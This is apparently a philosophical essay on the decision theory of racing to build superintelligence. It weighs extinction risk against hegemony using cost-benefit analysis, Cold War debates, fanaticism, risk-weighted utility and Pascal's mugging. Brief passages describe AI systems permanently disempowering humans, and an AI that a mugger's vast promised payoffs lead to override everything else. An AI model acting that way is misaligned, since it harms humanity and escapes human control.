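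Extinction would kill all 330 million Americans, a loss of $3.9 quadrillion if each life is valued at $11.8 million. Each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing $39 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. To justify a 5% risk of extinction for a 95% chance of hegemony, hegemony would have to be worth about $205 trillion to Americans, or nearly seven years of national output, even with no weight given to people in other countries.

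Scaling up in proportion from the price people accept for small risks probably understates how bad large risks are. Someone who accepts $1,180 to take a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would probably not accept $2.36 million, the proportional price, to take a 1-in-5 chance.

Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis because they think the argument from future generations "overshoots". A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of those generations would have to tax its present citizens heavily to fund tiny reductions in risk, and perhaps build underground colonies to repopulate the Earth. Voters would reject this. An advocate of racing could similarly dismiss a limit of 1 in 17 million by arguing that it would rule out almost any new technology. The cost-benefit figures are harder to dismiss because they come from what citizens already pay to stay alive.

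### Better dead than red

A leader who fears defeat will object that holding back would lead to a rival's hegemony instead of survival as usual. Take the case most favourable to him, in which the rival is certain to win if he holds back and he is certain to win if he races and humanity survives. Suppose also that he values his own hegemony no more than ordinary survival. On the scale that puts extinction at 0 and survival at 1, racing is worth 1 − p and holding back is worth r, the value of life under the rival. He should race if

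p < 1 − r

If life under the rival is 90% as good as ordinary survival, a decision-maker who maximizes expected utility should accept up to a 10% risk of extinction to avoid defeat. If it is 50% as good, they should accept a risk of up to 50%. If life under the rival has negative value, with extinction counted as zero, they should prefer certain extinction to defeat.

People argued about r during the Cold War under the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought communist domination was a lesser evil than human extinction, if those were the only alternatives. Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, said he would rather accept Nazi rule than risk ending humanity. Christianity Today (1958) attacked Russell's view, which the writer Philip Toynbee shared, as a flight from martyrdom and a new low in "moral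 expediency".

Martyrdom is a weak comparison for risking extinction. The Cold War commentary *quick and the dead* argues that a man may choose death for himself only for the sake of life for others, and that he cannot take part in the suicide of the human race. A martyr's death can protect a community or faith that outlives him, but extinction would leave no one to benefit and would kill billions of people who never agreed to the sacrifice.

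The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) made a better argument, that defeat might be permanent. Some advocates of disarmament hoped that people could resist communist rule from within. Hook replied that a communist dictatorship sets up its own underground to destroy the real one, and that a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could threaten to wipe out any community that sheltered resisters. Hook wrote that freedom was at stake, including the freedom to say "no" to tyranny. Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictator protected by robotic soldiers is an updated version of this argument.

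Permanence does not by itself make defeat as bad as extinction, for the same reason that it does not make hegemony vastly better than survival. Defeat is worse than extinction only if life under the rival would be worse than no life at all. A leader who believes this should ask himself whether, after losing, he would want to kill everyone on Earth, including his own people, to end the rival's rule. Hundreds of millions of people lived under Soviet and Chinese communism, and very few critics of either regime would say that killing them all would have been better for them.

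A more serious worry is that a regime with superintelligence might be far crueller than any before it. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 90% chance that life under the rival would have a value of 0.8 and a 10% chance that it would be a horror with a value of −5. Then r is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.22, and the limit on acceptable risk rises from 20% to 78%. This reasoning is valid, but it also applies to the leader's own side, so h falls too if his successors might become monstrous.

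### Kavka's choice between two disasters

In "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a Cold War superpower deciding whether to keep its nuclear deterrent. Keeping it risks nuclear war, while giving it up risks domination by the other superpower, a lesser but more likely disaster.

Kavka argued that neither standard rule works well for a superpower choosing between nuclear deterrence and disarmament. Expected utility depends on numbers that nobody can estimate reliably. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would require the superpower to disarm however unlikely nuclear war was. He instead proposed a disaster-avoidance principle of choosing the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. He concluded that nuclear deterrence is permissible on utilitarian grounds.

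The principle is attractive for the AI race because a leader needs to know only which option is more likely to end in extinction or defeat. In the earlier example with a 20% extinction risk and an even chance of winning, racing ends in one or the other 60% of the time. Holding back does so only if the rival races anyway, so the principle favours racing if the rival is more than 60% likely to race. Under expected utility, with life under the rival worth 0.5 and hegemony worth no more than survival, the threshold was about 73%. The principle's threshold is lower because it treats defeat and extinction alike.

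Kavka meant his principle for disasters of roughly the same order of magnitude. Domination and a nuclear war that leaves survivors might meet that condition, but domination and extinction meet it only if the leader counts just the people now alive, and perhaps not even then. On Sagan's figure, counting future generations makes extinction more than 60,000 times worse than the deaths of everyone now living. Anyone who applies Kavka's principle to the AI race must first show that defeat is nearly as bad as extinction.

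### Defeat and loss of control in AI models

Some models of the AI race assume that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyzes an agreement between two powers that relies on tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 1. If one cheats and a race follows, victory is worth more than 1, but defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If victory is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if it gives a state at least a 74% chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs.

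Aarne and Petrie say it is probably unrealistic to assume that defeat is as bad as extinction, since states "would likely prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". They say dropping this assumption could make cheating more tempting. If defeat is worth 0.5, a state needs only a 61% chance of winning to gain from cheating. If it is worth 0.8, the state needs only 44%, so it would gain by breaking the agreement even if cheating gave it no head start. Their conclusion that an agreement could be stable therefore depends partly on the assumption that defeat is as bad as extinction.

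In Katzke and Futerman's example, where the rival might build superintelligence regardless of what the United States did, the same assumption instead made racing look better.

Human disempowerment by AI differs from both extinction and defeat. People would survive, but they would permanently lose control of important decisions to an AI system. The basic model counts this as extinction, and forecasts often combine the two. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment", without dividing the 5% between them.

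Separating extinction from disempowerment changes the required h less than one might expect. Suppose racing brings a 20% chance of losing control, half of which ends in extinction and half in disempowerment. If life under the AI is worth 0.5, h must exceed 1.19, compared with 1.25 when disempowerment is rated as badly as extinction. If it is worth −1, because the AI keeps people alive in misery, h must exceed 1.38. A leader would probably rate life under an AI below life under a rival government, because human rulers need other people and share some of their concerns. But some philosophers regard AI systems as humanity's descendants if the systems have a moral status comparable to ours. A leader who agreed, and expected such systems to replace us, would rate extinction as less bad, which would raise h.

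### When only the lead matters

The argument so far has assumed that each outcome has a value of its own. Some leaders may care mainly about being ahead. Let x be how well the state does and y how well its rival does, and suppose the leader's utility is

x − λy

where λ (lambda) measures how much he minds the rival doing well. In ordinary survival, both states get 1. Under the state's own hegemony, it gets 1.2 and the rival 0.5, and under the rival's hegemony these are reversed. If everyone dies, both get 0.

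| λ | Survival | Own hegemony | Rival's hegemony | h | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.58 | 7.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | undefined | any risk below 100% |

When λ is 1, only the gap between the two states matters. Extinction leaves no gap, so it is worth exactly as much as peace between equals. S − E is then zero, h is undefined, and any chance of ending up ahead of the other state justifies any risk of extinction short of certainty.

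Once λ passes about 0.42, the leader considers defeat worse than extinction, even though his own people would still live at half their present standard under the rival. He prefers extinction because he can't bear the rival's success.

A planner who scores outcomes only by who is ahead has assumed indifference between peace and the death of everyone, which no government would admit to. Concern for relative position can also favour restraint. Aarne and Petrie describe states that mostly want to keep their current holdings and relative position, and for them victory is worth little more than 1. Such a state has almost nothing to gain from racing unless it expects to fall behind by holding back.

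### Forbidding the gamble outright

Some writers, such as the American journalist Jonathan Schell, have rejected this kind of weighing altogether. In *The fate of the Earth* (1982), Schell argued that the risk of extinction is different in kind from any other, because every other risk lies "within the frame of life" and extinction would shatter the frame. The chance of extinction may be a fraction, he wrote, but the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that we have "no right to gamble", and that the possibility that a nuclear war would end humanity should count morally the same as certainty.

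A related rule ranks options by their chance of extinction and considers everything else only to break ties. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* places rules of this kind in a tradition that follows the maxim "Live to fight another day".

Both positions violate the continuity axiom, so a government following either would have to abandon research on a cure for cancer if it raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

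An outright ban on risking extinction also fails when no option is safe, because it forbids every option. Treating extinction as infinitely bad fails too, because it ranks all the options equal. A leader is probably in this situation. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. He puts it at about 3% over the next century from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Holding back from superintelligence would remove neither danger. Matthew Rendall makes the same point about climate policy in a 2017 workshop draft, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. Unchecked emissions might end in catastrophe, but cutting them conceivably might too, by causing a depression that brought militarist governments to power and led to nuclear war.

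A leader who believed that his own hegemony had infinite value could also use Schell's arithmetic to justify racing. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use the term "infinity-obsessed" for theories that prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, to any finite payoff, however certain.

The survival-first rule does better if it means choosing the option with the lowest extinction risk, but the results are strange. If the risk is 10% when a rival races alone and 20% when both race, the state must submit, however badly the rival would govern. The rule sounds like a ban on racing, but it can require the state to race because of a one-point difference in risk that nobody could measure. This happens if the state expects a 24% risk from its own system and a 25% risk from a rival system that is otherwise certain to arrive.

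*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* observes that most defenders of the precautionary principle avoid this kind of absolutism by allowing some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. The principle tells people to act against serious dangers before the evidence is complete. Once its defenders allow trade-offs, a large enough prize can justify some risk of extinction, and the argument again depends on the size of h. Saying that the principle is meant for cases where nobody knows the probabilities doesn't help much. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier proofs that some precise versions of the principle conflict with other criteria of rational choice, and finds that the conflict remains in those cases.

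Rendall offers a more modest defence of caution that treats extinction as an enormous but finite loss. He describes a doctor choosing between two drugs for moderate acne. One will relieve it, and the other has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. She should choose the safer drug even if death is only finitely bad. If a complete cure adds 1% as much value as death would take away, the break-even risk of death is about 1%.

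Rendall would still rule out gambles with humanity's survival in practice, because he thinks this rule of thumb leads to better results than calculating each case afresh. He takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that well-grounded fears of disaster should outweigh equally well-grounded hopes. To avoid paralysis, Rendall limits the rule to a few threats, such as thermonuclear war, where there is good reason to think one course of action is more dangerous than the other.

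This version of the rule applies well to a state whose rival is keeping a verifiable pause. Racing would then add a risk of extinction that holding back would avoid, and ambition would be the state's only reason to race. The rule helps much less when the rival is already building, because extinction is then possible whatever the state does. The leader has to estimate how much racing would add to that risk and how much worse defeat would be than ordinary survival.

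## When the argument becomes fanatical

If a leader agrees to weigh extinction against other outcomes, the formula h > 1/(1 − p) favors taking any risk short of certainty when h is large enough. A 50% risk requires an h above 2, a 99.9% risk requires an h above 1,000, and a 99.9999% risk requires an h above a million. People who accept the reasoning at 50% often find it mad at 99.9999%. Philosophers call the willingness to accept it even at such extreme risks fanaticism.

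### What fanaticism is

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε greater than zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a lottery yielding V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

In the AI race, ε is the chance of surviving, 1 − p. Extinction has value 0, ordinary survival v and hegemony V. Wilkinson's zero need not stand for an empty world, because his definition, like h, depends only on the differences in value between outcomes. A fanatical leader believes that for every extinction risk short of certainty, some form of hegemony would be good enough to justify it. For a leader who maximises expected utility, this means h has no upper limit.

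Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. If she maximises expected value, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the bednets would save a billion people. Wilkinson admits that he finds this verdict counterintuitive, but he defends it. Unlike a gamble that risks extinction for hegemony, his donor's gamble does not endanger humanity if it fails.

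Fanaticism in this sense differs from zealotry, which is devotion to a cause beyond what its merits warrant. A general who would accept a 60% risk of extinction for his nation's glory, but no greater risk for any prize, may be a zealot. He is not a fanatic, because his h can never exceed 2.5. An actuary who ranks options by the expected number of happy lives is a fanatic, even if she has no interest in politics and never takes a risk.

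At p = 25%, the argument for racing is not fanatical. It requires an h of 1.33, and humanity would have a 75% chance of surviving. Someone who rejects fanaticism and thinks nothing could be more than twice as good as survival could still accept that gamble. A critic would do better to object, for instance, that hegemony is not worth a third more than survival, or that no leader has the right to risk other people's lives for it.

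The argument begins to look fanatical when survival is very unlikely. Wilkinson's definition sets no cut-off, because it describes a general view rather than a single choice. A leader whose h could reach but not exceed 10,000 would race at a 99.9% risk of extinction without endorsing fanaticism, though most people would find the choice just as appalling.

The argument is fanatical in the strict sense when its defender holds that, whatever the risk, some prize is large enough to justify it. Suppose a critic persuades him that the risk is 50%, not 10%, and he replies that the prize includes other galaxies. She then shows that the risk is 95%, and he replies that his state would hold those galaxies for a billion years. If he can always enlarge the prize, no estimate of the risk could count against racing.

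### Fanaticism about disasters

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also defines a negative version: for any finite loss and any probability above zero, however small, there is a larger loss so bad that it is better to suffer the first for certain than to risk the second with that probability.

Negative fanaticism can favour caution. Russell cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one part in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 lives directly. A leader who accepted certain defeat for such a tiny gain in safety would be reasoning like the donor who funds positronium research.

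Fanaticism can also favour racing if the leader fears a monstrous rival. Suppose ordinary survival is worth 1, extinction 0, and rule by an extremely cruel rival −998. If holding back gives a 99.9% chance of ordinary survival and a 0.1% chance of the rival's rule, it is worth 0.999 − 0.998 = 0.001. If the leader values his own hegemony no more than survival, and expects to win if humanity survives, racing is worth 1 − p, where p is the risk of extinction. He should therefore race at any risk below 99.9%. So an advocate who only wants to prevent a rival's dominance can be a fanatic without claiming that H is large.

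### The devil's ladder

Beckstead and Thomas begin their paper on tiny probabilities with a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and the holder dies that night.

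A leader could climb a similar ladder towards hegemony. He starts with ordinary survival guaranteed, which has a value of 1. At each step, an adviser offers a plan that keeps 99% of the current chance of survival and makes the prize ten times as valuable.

| Steps taken | Chance of survival | Value of the prize | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 99% | 10 | 9.9 |
| 69 | 50% | 10⁶⁹ | 5 × 10⁶⁸ |
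| 230 | 10% | 10²³⁰ | 10²²⁹ |
| 500 | 0.7% | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 6.6 × 10⁴⁹⁷ |

The prize would need to grow by only about 1% to offset each step's added danger, so a tenfold increase looks well worth the risk. But a leader who takes all 500 steps has exchanged certain survival for a 99.3% chance of killing everyone.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features: recklessness, timidity or a failure of transitivity. Recklessness is their name for what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. Timidity means that at some point even a tiny loss of probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however vast. Transitivity requires anyone who ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. The proof does not assume expected utility. If a leader is never timid, some larger prize will always persuade him to accept a slightly lower probability of winning, and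 transitivity then commits him to preferring the last gamble in the sequence to the first.

Everyday examples make both timidity and recklessness look foolish. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Francis describes a timid person who runs out of toilet paper because a car might kill him on the way to the shops, and a reckless one who borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to start paying for a party because his lottery ticket might win.

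A leader with intransitive preferences would approve of every step up the ladder and still prefer the bottom to the top. What happens to humanity would then depend on whether his adviser presents the plan in 500 parts or all at once. This is a practical worry because governments and companies in a race could make their decisions piecemeal, dropping one safety test this month and another the next. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to abandon transitivity, but they think it is fair to treat their results as some evidence against it.

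Each step up the ladder multiplies the prize, but real shortcuts in a race only raise the state's chance of winning it, which can't exceed 100%. If a state already has an even chance, and life under the rival is no worse than extinction, all its shortcuts together can at most double the expected payoff if humanity survives, so they can't justify cutting the chance of survival by more than half. The prize also has physical limits. A hegemon who started with eight billion people and multiplied them tenfold at every step would rule more people than there are atoms in the observable universe well before the hundredth step, when the chance of survival would still be 37%. So the extreme gambles at the top of the ladder are a problem for theories of choice and for advocates who can always imagine a bigger prize.

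### Bankman-Fried's bet

In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried said publicly that he would keep accepting such gambles. He was then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year, and a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian of Jeremy Bentham's kind and said he felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means treating a 50% chance of two happy worlds as being as good as one happy world for certain.

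The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised some caveats and then accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen asked whether this would not lead him "into nonexistence", he replied that it would not necessarily do so, since it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

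The first round, in the notation of the AI race, has an h of 2 and a p of 49%, just under the break-even risk of 50%. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number has risen from 1 to 1.22, with a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of none. After 100 rounds it is 7.2, and the chance that anyone is alive is less than 1 in 10²⁹.

A risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, because one more round always raises the expected value. But if he never stops, he is certain to lose everything eventually, which is the worst result by his own standard. Choices that each maximise expected value can therefore add up to the worst available plan.

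One of Bankman-Fried's caveats is important for the AI race. He asked whether the two Earths were in "noninteracting universes", because if they were in the same one, people from the first might eventually have settled the second anyway. In that case a win would not really double the value. The same doubt applies, as noted earlier, to counting distant galaxies as part of the prize of hegemony.

### Bounding utility

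The simplest way to avoid recklessness is to put a ceiling on utility, which, as an earlier section showed, also limits the risk worth taking. A leader whose utility has a ceiling stops climbing the ladder of gambles once the prize brings him close to it, because the next tenfold increase adds almost no utility and still takes away 1% of his chance of survival. An expected-utility maximiser is timid if and only if his utility has a ceiling.

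Beckstead and Thomas describe an odd choice near the ceiling. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to it, and she must choose between two coin tosses. In one, heads brings ten billion happy years and tails an hour of misery. In the other, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails an hour and one second of misery. She should choose the first, because the extra second of misery matters more to her than all the extra years. They also doubt that the value of other people's lives has a ceiling, since the millionth life saved seems to matter as much as the first. A ceiling is easier to defend for the value of a ruler's own power or luxury than for the value of the lives his rule might benefit.

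A ceiling also makes choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. Suppose every good life anywhere counts towards the same total. If remote galaxies had once been full of happy people, the total would be closer to the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be nearly pointless. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt. A leader deciding whether to race would need historical and astronomical evidence about how much good the universe already contained.

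Some bounded scales avoid this but can introduce another kind of fanaticism. Russell gives an example in which the utility of n happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ, which approaches 0 but never reaches it. To apply it to the race, let n count billions of lives, with 0 for extinction, 1 for survival and 2 for hegemony. The utilities are −1, −0.5 and −0.25, so h is 1.5. Adding happy people in a distant galaxy multiplies all three utilities by the same amount and leaves h unchanged. But if the scale also covers miserable lives, as negative values of n, ten billion of them have a utility of −1,024 and twenty billion a utility of about −1 million, with no lower limit. A leader using this scale would not be swayed by enormous promises, but would accept almost any extinction risk to avoid a slight chance of a sufficiently miserable world under his rival.

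### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and some philosophers still defend the idea under the name Nicolausian discounting. If a leader ignored every chance below 1%, he would refuse step 459 of the ladder, where his chance of survival first drops below 1%. By then he would have accepted a 99% risk of extinction. To stop at a 90% risk, he would have to ignore every chance below 10%.

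The same rule would let him ignore a small risk of extinction. With a threshold of 1%, a race with a 0.9% risk counts as safe, so he would run it for the slightest advantage, although it would kill 72 million people in expectation. He could take an equal risk the following year, and after 100 such decisions the total risk would be about 60%. With a threshold of 10%, he could ignore the 5% median forecast of extinction.

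He could apply the threshold only to prizes, but he would need a reason to treat disasters differently. Hans Jonas's view that fears of disaster should outweigh equally well-grounded hopes might provide one. In practice, people often neglect small chances of harm. Wilkinson cites studies in which many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk, and in which participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. Wilkinson considers this plainly foolish and takes it as a reason to distrust intuitions about tiny probabilities, including the intuition that fanaticism is absurd.

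The rule also depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Hegemony could unfold in a million slightly different ways, each with a chance below 1%, and so could extinction. A leader who listed them all separately would ignore everything. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a thin slice at each end, except to break ties. The leader would still ignore extinction if its probability were smaller than the slice. A tiny difference in probability can also decide the choice. With a 1% cut-off, a leader could accept a 1.01% chance of survival for a large enough prize, but would refuse a 0.99% chance however large the prize.

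The philosopher Bradley Monton gives a better reason to avoid long shots: we live only once. Someone who takes a good bet thousands of times will almost certainly come out ahead, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-billion gamble until a win is likely. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in morality, because many people make choices, and if they all take such gambles, some will pay off.

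His reply works for donors to charity, since one donor's failure leaves the others free to try again, but not for gambles that risk extinction, where the first failure leaves nobody to try again. Wilkinson suggests in a footnote that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers. A leader could rely on that only if he would be satisfied for another civilisation to win the bet after his own had lost.

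### Giving the worst outcome more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that a person's attitude to risk is separate from both their utilities and their probabilities. Her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds a weighted gain for each step up to a better one. Expected utility weights each gain by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak weights it by a function r of that probability, which for a cautious person is smaller than the probability itself.

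In the basic race, the worst outcome is extinction and the improvement is H − E, which a state gets with probability 1 − p. Racing is therefore better when

r(1 − p) × h > 1

If the leader's r squares every probability, the condition becomes h > 1/(1 − p)².

| Extinction risk p | h must exceed, under expected utility | h must exceed, with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
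| 25% | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

A leader with an h of 2 would accept a risk of up to 29% instead of 50%. He would also refuse the first round of Cowen's game, because 0.51² × 2 is only 0.52.

Caution of this kind also weakens the case for racing out of fear. In the earlier example, the rival was certain to race, and joining in raised the extinction risk from 10% to 20%. Expected utility favoured racing if h was above 0.63. With squared probabilities, h must exceed 1.03, so a state that valued its own hegemony no more than ordinary survival would accept defeat rather than race.

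Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory does not rule out fanaticism. Squaring the probabilities makes a small chance much smaller, but a large enough prize can still make up for the reduction. Each step on the ladder keeps 98% of the weighted chance instead of 99% and still brings a tenfold gain.

The main drawback of weighting probabilities to reflect risk aversion is that a choice can depend on possibilities it does not affect. Take a leader who squares the probability of each gain, and who values hegemony at 1.5, the status quo at 1 and extinction at 0. If racing carries a 20% risk of extinction, it is worth 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96, so he holds back and gets 1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of a scientific breakthrough that would safely give him everything he wanted from hegemony, whatever he decides today. His chance of survival if he races is now 90%, so racing is worth 0.81 ×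 1.5, or about 1.22. Holding back is worth 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 1.13, so he races. Yet his decision matters only if the breakthrough does not come, and in that case he would rather have held back. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which two options should be compared only by what happens where their results differ.

The choice of r is as open as the choice of h. Cubing the probabilities instead of squaring them would raise the h required at a 50% risk from 4 to 8, and the theory does not determine which a leader should use. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) widens the family of possible rules further.

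Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that a cautious person need not abandon expected utility, because the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. In the basic race, for example, a leader who squares probabilities and has an h of 4 makes the same decisions as an expected-utility maximiser with an h of 2.

### Accepting fanaticism

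Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. Some of his reasons are the problems with timidity already described, including the dependence on ancient Egypt. He adds that people who reject fanaticism will sometimes rank two options one way while knowing that they would reverse the ranking if they learned more, whatever they learned.

A leader who followed him would have trouble being content with hegemony. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value would therefore trade any prize she won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show, without assuming expected utility, that anyone who is reckless must prefer some gamble to every prize it could pay. A fanatical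 leader who had won "permanent" hegemony would therefore stake it again as soon as someone offered him a suitable gamble.

He would also become obsessed with infinite payoffs, as would a leader who applied Schell's arithmetic to hegemony. If a tiny chance of some vast finite prize is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build a magnificent utopia and are nearly sure that no infinite payoff is possible. They would still spend almost all their resources on research into infinite payoffs, because they could never be certain that it would fail.

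Being only partly convinced of fanaticism may not make a leader much less reckless. A leader might be 99% confident in a theory that caps utility and 1% confident in one that doesn't. If he handles his moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, he adds the two theories' utilities, each with a positive weight. A sum that contains an unbounded part is itself unbounded, so he ends up as reckless as someone certain of the unbounded theory. Beckstead and Thomas treat this as a serious problem for that way of handling moral uncertainty. One alternative is to act on the theory one finds most likely.

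Fanaticism still does not lead straight to racing, because a fanatic has to consider every long shot, including those that open up if humanity survives. Let g be the chance that, if the state holds back, it will eventually reach something just as good as hegemony by a safe route. If V is the value of that prize, holding back is worth at least gV and racing is worth (1 − p)V. V cancels, and racing is better only if

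p < 1 − g

If g, the chance that humanity would reach a comparable prize without the race, is 10%, then no prize, however large, justifies a risk of extinction above 90%. If g is 50%, the limit falls to 50%. Beckstead and Thomas similarly suggest that the best way to pursue infinite payoffs is probably to help our descendants survive and flourish for a long time. To justify near-certain extinction, an advocate must therefore either claim that humanity would almost certainly never reach anything comparable without the race, or value his own state's rule so highly that nothing else is comparable.

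### Russell's doubts and Tarsney's middle ground

Russell does not think anyone has proved fanaticism true. One of the main arguments for it relies on separability, the principle that the best choice here should not depend on what happens in places we cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas show that separability leads to fanaticism if one also accepts that a much larger chance of many more happy lives is better than a smaller chance of fewer. But Russell shows that separability is inconsistent when applied to lotteries with no largest prize.

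In lottery W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and creates 2 happy lives if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there. But Russell uses an extra coin to link the lotteries. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice W's result. On tails, X and Y swap roles. Each still has the right odds, but together they always create twice W's result, the same number as the two copies of W, so the two copies cannot be better.

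Restricting separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes removes the contradiction and restores the argument for fanaticism. Russell finds the restricted principle less compelling than the unrestricted one. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every consistent view is strange.

Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti-fanaticism*, argues that the common intuition against fanaticism is untenable in its fully general form because it conflicts with three very plausible principles, including acyclicity, which forbids circular preferences. He is not arguing for fanaticism. According to a forum summary of the paper, he thinks sceptics of fanaticism should adopt permissivism, a middle position on which extreme gambles are neither better nor worse than safe options.

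Under permissivism, a leader who faced a 99.9% risk of extinction and a sufficiently vast prize would be allowed either to race or to hold back. That would undercut premise 3, under which he must choose the option with the higher expected utility, so it would no longer follow that the state *should* race. But it would not protect his citizens much, since he could still race. Russell calls an earlier version of Tarsney's position a "half-hearted" rejection of fanaticism because it does not condemn the gamble.

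## Where the argument resembles Pascal's mugging

A fanatical leader can talk himself into a terrible gamble. The danger grows when someone else names the prize, because that person can pick whatever number will win his agreement. Philosophers study this problem through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. It is named after Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet even if God probably does not exist. The mugger needs to promise only a finite reward.

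### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

A standard formal version of Occam's razor halves a claim's probability for each extra bit of information needed to state it. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability is tiny. But a single extra arrow turns 3^^^3 into 3^^^^3, so the number of lives can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would laugh at the stranger, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI might multiply the lives by the probability and let the result override everything else, including the fate of the Earth.

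*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so in exchange for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, he offers to return tomorrow with ten times its value. Pascal puts the chance that he would see the 100 livres at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the value, and Pascal answers that he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much less credible than one of 100.

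The mugger then claims to be from the Seventh Dimension and able to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal estimates a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise he made. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over his wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one.

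Let q be the chance that the mugger delivers, V the reward and c the price. Pascal should pay if

qV > c

Pascal's mistake, if it is one, was to fix q, his probability that the mugger would deliver, before he heard V, the promised payoff. Once q is fixed above zero and his utility has no upper limit, some V will always be large enough to make him hand over the wallet. If his utility were capped at a million happy days, he would keep the wallet unless he thought the chance of delivery was better than one in a million.

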